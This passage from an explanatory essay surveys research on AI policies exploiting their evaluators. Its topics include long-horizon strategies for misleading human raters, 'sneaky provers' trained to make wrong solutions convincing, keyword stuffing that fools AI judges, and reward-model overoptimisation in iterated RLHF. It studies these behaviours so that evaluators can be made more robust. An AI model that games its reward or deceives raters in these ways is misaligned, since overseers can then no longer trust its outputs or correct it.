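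In one test by Krueger and colleagues, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own past self. Cooperating lowers its current reward and raises the next one, so an agent trained only on the current reward should always defect. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs several learners in parallel and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Some agents learned to cooperate with their future selves, although their individual reward was unchanged. An honest admission resembles cooperation in this game because it gives up approval now and may raise trust later.

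A company creates a similar outer loop if it trains several versions of a policy and keeps the one that raters approve most often over a long period. In 1,000 answers, a version with u = 0.45 gets about 633 approvals, give or take 15. A version with u = 0.55 gets none once raters know its scheme. The company would favour the first version, even if each version was trained with rewards for one answer at a time.

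This works only if raters can tell the versions apart and have time to react to each one. If the versions share raters who can't distinguish them, those raters will trust a careful version less because of the others' deceptions. Raters must also still be judging the answers. When the reward comes from a fixed model trained on past verdicts, no answer can affect later trust until the company retrains that model.

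Krueger and colleagues propose rotating learners among separate environments so that no learner benefits from its own earlier actions. Rotation removed the hidden incentive in their simple tests, but it didn't work well in a simulated news recommender. In a rating programme, giving each policy new raters for every batch would remove its incentive to build trust and later exploit it, but would also remove its incentive to deserve trust.

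Garcia Segura and colleagues tested longer horizons on a language model with 2 billion parameters. Two copies played repeated games. One updated after every episode of 20 rounds. The other updated only after five episodes, using its total reward, and its prompt included a running count of past outcomes, so it could learn how its behaviour affected the other player's updates. When both players trained in the ordinary way on the prisoner's dilemma, they ended up always defecting. The player with the longer horizon instead steered its opponent into behaviour it could exploit. In games that rewarded cooperation, it steered its opponent towards outcomes that were good for both.

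A policy that optimizes for reward in future episodes won't necessarily be honest, because its best strategy depends on how raters learn. Honesty can be the best strategy if raters punish each exposed deception, but if they learn by trial and error, it may be best to mislead them just under half the time.

The horizon also has to be longer than the raters' reaction time. If raters respond immediately and ignore the policy for three answers after each deception, the policy needs credit for only those three answers. If a bad approval comes to light only after another 1,000 answers, a horizon of 20 or even 500 has no effect. A fixed window of 2,000 answers would still not discourage the policy from misleading raters in the second half, because the loss of trust would come in the next window. A window that moves forward with each answer would avoid this problem, because every answer would get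 credit for what happened over the following 2,000.

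## Evaluators retrained while the policy trains

The juror in the Old Bailey experiment never changed, so whatever had convinced it before kept working. Companies that train on human approval usually update their evaluator. They collect new verdicts, use them to train a new reward model that predicts which answers raters prefer, and then train the policy against that model.

Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, distinguishes adaptation to a fixed evaluator from evaluator-policy co-adaptation, in which developers also revise the evaluator in response to the policy. A defence that works in one case may not work in the other. Wahi's example of the fixed case comes from his *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), where an automatic optimizer rewrote a defect-finding agent's instructions in a way that made it fill its explanations with keywords that an AI judge weighted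 heavily. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent identified defects no more precisely. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026), acceptance also rose in 12 training set-ups with frozen judges, but accuracy on new maths problems never improved by more than four percentage points.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), describes a cycle in which developers retrain reward models, strengthen judges or add adversarial examples, and the policy then adapts to the improved evaluator. Each repair may remove a weakness or only redirect the policy to another one. The main risk the survey identifies is that the policy and the evaluator will settle on blind spots they share.

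The effect of retraining should depend largely on the data used to retrain the evaluator. Data on which answers were right can correct the evaluator's mistakes, but more approvals from the same raters can at best help it predict those raters more accurately, including when they are wrong.

### A helpful prover and a sneaky one

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, gave their evaluator the truth. They trained a small language model, the verifier, to judge a much larger one, the prover, on grade-school maths problems with known answers. The prover had two roles, set by its prompt. As the helpful prover, it earned reward for correct solutions that convinced the verifier. As the sneaky prover, it earned reward for incorrect solutions that did. Each round had two steps:

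1. The verifier learned to predict which solutions were correct, using labelled solutions from the provers of earlier rounds.
2. The prover trained in both roles against this verifier.

The prover and the verifier both went back to their original weights at the start of each round. Only the verifier's training data carried over, and it grew to include the latest provers' tricks.

Within a round, the sneaky prover eventually wrote wrong solutions that the verifier scored as highly as the helpful prover's correct ones, though this took more training steps in later rounds. Kirchner and colleagues also attacked the verifiers with separate provers trained only to deceive. After the initial round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 steps against verifiers originally trained with a hundredth of the prover's computing power. Verifiers trained with a thousandth remained exploitable until round 4.

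Training became unstable when the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust over the rounds, possibly because the sneaky prover could more easily predict its mistakes.

Kirchner and colleagues also analyze the ideal version of the game, in which the verifier commits to its verdicts first and the provers then respond as well as they can. They prove that at equilibrium, the verifier accepts the helpful prover's correct solutions (completeness) and no prover can make it accept a wrong one (soundness). If any wrong solution could convince the verifier, the sneaky prover would use it, and the verifier would do better by changing its verdict. In Bayesian persuasion, by contrast, the sender commits first and the receiver responds. In the running example, a verifier that accepted every supported answer and nothing else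 would hold the approval rate to 1/3 and the sender's advantage to 0.

The proof assumes that the verifier could in principle work out whether a solution is correct from the problem and the solution. This is reasonable for arithmetic, where a wrong solution contains the error. But a policy that leaves out five unfavourable studies can produce the same display as one that found no such studies. Retraining can't teach an evaluator that sees only the display to tell these cases apart.

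### What happened to human judges

Neither model trained on human verdicts, but Kirchner and colleagues also gave contractors up to 45 seconds to judge each solution. They judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately in later rounds. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's, and more of them were correct.

The sneaky prover's solutions became harder to judge. Early ones often had several obvious mistakes, while later ones might have a single subtle flaw, such as one phrase of the problem turned into the wrong equation. Kirchner and colleagues warn that this test was a pilot with design flaws. The solutions changed in these tests, but the contractors didn't become better or worse judges through practice, as the people in the laboratory experiments could.

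Another version of the game was closer to ordinary approval training. The prover had no assigned role and earned reward only for convincing the verifier, whether or not its solution was correct. Each round continued until fewer than 20% of the prover's solutions were correct, and the verifier then retrained on labelled examples. In later rounds, the prover generally took longer to fall below 20%, and with some verifiers it eventually did not do so within 8,000 steps. So an evaluator retrained on labelled examples can become much harder to exploit, even if nobody rewards the policy directly for correctness.

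Human judges' accuracy didn't change significantly over the rounds in this version, although this evidence also comes from a flawed pilot. Helping people may require rewarding the policy for correctness as well as retraining its evaluator.

The balance of the reward also affected how easily the verifier was fooled. In the main version, a solution that convinced the verifier less than average got a flat penalty, whether the prover was helpful or sneaky. When Kirchner and colleagues instead put correctness first for the helpful prover and incorrectness first for the sneaky one, the verifier became easier to fool between rounds 1 and 3, and harder to fool again only from round 5. They suspect that the two provers quickly developed different styles, which let the verifier tell them apart without learning to find errors.

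### Removing the cost in accuracy

Training for checkable solutions reduced accuracy, a loss Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the prover from the original game reached 60% accuracy, compared with 80% for a model trained only to get the right answer. The more accurate model's solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible, and contractors judged them more slowly and less accurately.

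Kim and Lee split the prover's job between a solver and a translator. They first trained the solver to get right answers, then froze it and trained the translator to rewrite its solutions in a form the verifier could check. The translator had to keep the solver's final answer. A sneaky translator argued for a wrong answer and was given the right one to avoid. Kim and Lee retrained the verifier every round on solutions with true labels, giving the most weight to solutions from the latest translators.

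The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time on new problems. Its accuracy was 56.9%, compared with 57.0% for the solver alone and 22.3% for Kim and Lee's version of the original game. The sneaky translator needed more steps to find convincing wrong solutions in the second round than in the first.

The comparison with the original game probably overstates the benefit. Kim and Lee acknowledge that their version of that game gave the prover no chance to reason before writing its proof, which may explain part of its low accuracy. They also didn't test the method with people, so it isn't known whether people find the translated solutions easier to judge. When the solver is wrong, as it was on 43% of the test problems, even the faithful translator has to argue for a wrong answer, and raters are protected only if the verifier rejects the argument.

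In *SPC*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a sneaky generator alter one step of a correct solution and a critic try to detect the error. To check that the altered step was really wrong, they had another model finish the solution several times from the original step and several times from the altered one. They counted the alteration as an error only if the model succeeded at least 75% of the time from the original step and never from the altered one.

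After two rounds of this training, the critic's accuracy on one set of human-annotated solutions had risen from 70.8% to 77.7%. One drawback of the strict test for errors is that the critic never practises on mistakes that a solver sometimes recovers from. Chen and colleagues also found that the critic learned more from the game when it and the generator were evenly matched. The generator started out weaker and fell further behind, so they produced the second round of training data by pairing the improved generator with the original critic.

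Some later work leaves the verifier unchanged and lets it question the prover over several rounds. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 argued for wrong answers to difficult science questions, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted them in 6.1% of runs. When the prover was told that the verifier was a smaller model and to keep up a convincing defence, the rate rose to 9.1%. Nobody had trained the prover against this verifier, so these rates don't show how often it could succeed after such training. *Trust but Verify* (2026) reports that a frozen verifier's verdicts fall to near chance on questions where it lacks the necessary knowledge.

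### New reward models from fresh preferences

The most common form of co-adaptation is iterated reinforcement learning from human feedback (iterated RLHF), which involves no deliberate deception by any model. A company collects preferences about the current policy's answers, trains a new reward model on them, trains the policy against that reward model, and repeats. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) studied this process with simulated raters.

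A "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for the human raters and defined true quality. The policy had 410 million parameters and trained against much smaller proxy reward models, most with 70 million. In each of four rounds, the policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, the gold model chose between them, and a new proxy learned from these choices. The policy then trained against the proxy for 6,000 steps. The gap between the proxy's score and the gold score corresponds to the sender's advantage, since it measures how much the proxy overrates the policy's answers.

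In the first round, the gold score rose, then collapsed below zero once the policy had moved far enough from its starting point. With new data in later rounds, it stayed positive even when the policy moved just as far. The gap between the two scores narrowed from round to round, but the gains levelled off after about three rounds, and some of the gap remained after the fourth.

Average scores also did not show the whole problem. Wolf and colleagues compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores, and found that the two diverged again in every round as the policy's answers moved far from the kinds the proxy had been trained on.

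The results depended on what carried over between rounds.

| Choice in each round | Most reliable option | How the alternatives did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preference data | Pool the data from all rounds | Using only the latest data, or a fixed-size sample from all rounds, beat a single round by less |
| Reward model | Use the latest one, trained on the pooled data | Combining old and new models fell short at 70 million parameters but came close at 160 million |
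| Starting policy | Go back to the original policy | Continuing from the last policy did worst, and a blend of the two improved steadily without catching up |

Pooling gives the fourth proxy about 4,000 comparisons to learn from instead of 1,000. The fixed-size sample also mixed old and new data but did only slightly better than the latest data alone, so the benefit of pooling seems to come mainly from having more data.

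The results were less encouraging when each round started from the last round's policy. Policies that had already learned to exploit a proxy were hard to repair with a better proxy, and the average gold score didn't rise above zero in the third or fourth round. Resetting the policy avoids this but discards anything useful it had learned. Kirchner and colleagues also reset their prover every round. Much of the evidence that retraining an evaluator works therefore comes from policies that were reset before training against the new evaluator. A company that keeps training the same policy shouldn't expect equally good results.

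### When the raters can be misled

In Wolf and colleagues' experiment, the gold model's preferences defined what counted as good, so nobody could mislead the raters, and each round gave the proxy more ground truth. But human raters' approvals may be mistaken, so a company training on them might need to keep different data.

Suppose a policy uses the same trick equally often in three rounds. Raters approve every answer with the trick in the first two rounds, then learn from outcomes and reject every such answer in the third. A reward model trained only on the third round predicts an approval rate of 0 for the trick, while one trained on all three rounds predicts 2/3. If raters never approve an honest admission, the model trained on all three rounds still rewards the trick more than honesty, so pooling the data weakens the effect of what the raters learned. The company could keep the larger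 dataset and avoid this problem by having raters judge the old answers again.

Adding a few checked answers to a large set of approvals has a similar weakness. Suppose raters approve every misleading answer, and checkers correct a random 10% of those approvals. Even a reward model that identifies misleading answers perfectly will predict an approval rate of 0.9 for them, because 90% of their labels are still approvals. A model trained only on the checked answers would predict 0 for misleading answers, but it would have far fewer examples to learn from.

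The checked answers also need to be varied. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, Wahi's team tuned an AI judge until it agreed with human labels 80% of the time on 15 software directories. On the full set of 54 repositories, it agreed with them only 51.9% of the time.

### A reward model updated at every step

*Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) updated its reward model after every policy update, using checked answers to maths problems. The checker is a program that extracts the final answer from a solution and compares it with the known answer. In a test, 96% of the solutions it accepted were correct, but it accepted only 63% of the correct solutions because it often couldn't read unusual formats.

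Hong and colleagues therefore use the program only to find a correct solution among the policy's latest attempts at each problem. Another language model rewrites this solution to reach a wrong answer, and the reward model learns to score the correct version higher. The table gives average accuracy on five maths benchmarks for two small models.

| Reward used in training | Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion parameters) | Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters) |
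| --- | --- | --- |
| None (the model before training) | 54.9% | 38.5% |
| Fixed reward model | 38.9% | 24.8% |
| Reward model updated at every step | 58.0% | 42.7% |
| Checking program alone | 57.5% | 42.2% |

With the fixed reward model, the policy's reward jumped to nearly the maximum after about 120 steps, while its accuracy collapsed. When the reward model was updated during training, the reward stayed around half the maximum and accuracy kept improving. The fixed model failed even though it was given the correct answer to every problem it judged. Giving an evaluator the correct answers therefore isn't enough if the policy has time to find responses that the evaluator misjudges.

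An ordinary accuracy test wouldn't have predicted this failure. The fixed reward model correctly judged 89.4% of solutions on a standard benchmark, and the updated one stayed at about 89.7%. The benchmark measures how often a reward model misjudges other models' solutions, but training pushes the policy toward the solutions its reward model misjudges.

In the last row of the table, the checking program alone did almost as well as the updated reward model, so most of the improvement over the fixed model came from access to the truth. Joint training added only about half a percentage point. Joint training would be more valuable where a program can check some answers but not others, but Hong and colleagues didn't test this.

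Frequent updates leave the policy less time to use an exploit. Suppose a policy needs 120 steps to find a new exploit and each update to the evaluator removes the current one. If the company updates the evaluator every 100 steps, the policy never uses an exploit. With an update every 240 steps, it spends half of its training exploiting the evaluator, and with one every 6,000 steps, it spends 98%. This calculation assumes that every update removes the current exploit, which is much harder to ensure without ground truth. Kirchner and colleagues' results suggest that finding an exploit takes longer as the verifier improves, which would let the company update less often later on.

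### Evaluators that revise themselves without ground truth

In *EvoRS*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models on writing and role-play, where some tasks, such as writing a short story, have no answer key. They had an AI agent revise the reward system every five training steps. The agent reads the policy's recent answers and their scores, looks for signs that the scoring has gone wrong, and proposes several repairs. The training program tries each repair on the same recent answers and adopts the one that best fixes the problem without disturbing scores that already seemed sound. If none helps, it keeps the current system.

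Li and colleagues measured quality with three AI judges that were not used in training. They also counted how often the answers contained known forms of reward hacking, using a list that the agent never saw.

| Reward system | Writing quality | Hacking rate, writing | Role-play quality | Hacking rate, role-play |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (the model before training) | 54.9 | 7.7% | 60.9 | 6.1% |
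| Fixed criteria (RLAIF) | 56.3 | 13.8% | 59.9 | 7.4% |
| New criteria added during training (RLER) | 56.2 | 11.0% | 59.6 | 9.6% |
| Whole system revised (EvoRS) | 57.0 | 6.5% | 65.7 | 5.3% |

The third row shows that changing the evaluator during training isn't enough to prevent exploitation. RLER kept adding criteria in response to the policy's answers, but the hacking rate still rose on both tasks. Li and colleagues argue that how a system combines its criteria matters as much as the criteria. For example, a new criterion about unsupported statistics may barely lower the score of an answer that does well otherwise, whereas a separate penalty could lower it sharply. When they allowed the agent to change only the criteria, role-play quality fell from 65.7 to 61.2.

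They also trained a new policy from scratch with EvoRS's final reward system, which they kept fixed. The new policy's role-play quality was only 60.6, slightly below the untrained model's. The repairs had evidently been specific to one policy at one stage of its training. A company therefore can't assume that an evaluator hardened against one policy will be reliable with the next.

These results are weaker evidence about truth than the maths experiments, because AI judges measured quality. Using three judges makes it less likely that the policy had merely learned to score well with one. But all three might share a weakness with the model that supplied the reward, and the policy could exploit it without lowering any of their scores.

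Revising a judge can also make it more accurate in some cases and less accurate in others. *JET* (2026) compares a judge that changed over time with one that used a fixed rubric, on tasks where the true reward was known. The revised judge's errors were about a quarter smaller on partly completed tasks, but the fixed rubric was more accurate on complete failures. If a policy trained against the revised judge, its worst answers might gain the most from the change.

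It is still unclear how much outside evidence such systems need. Wang and colleagues' survey describes APO, which alternates between training the policy and training the reward model against it, without fresh human labels at every step. It also describes URPO, in which a single model both answers and judges. When trained only on rewards it generated itself, the model often failed to become a reliable judge, so it also needed human preference data. Human preferences can keep the judge close to what people approve of, but they can't correct it where people are misled. One could measure the difference by running a procedure like EvoRS on maths problems, hiding the answers from the agent that revises the reward, and checking whether the policy's accuracy rises along with its reward.
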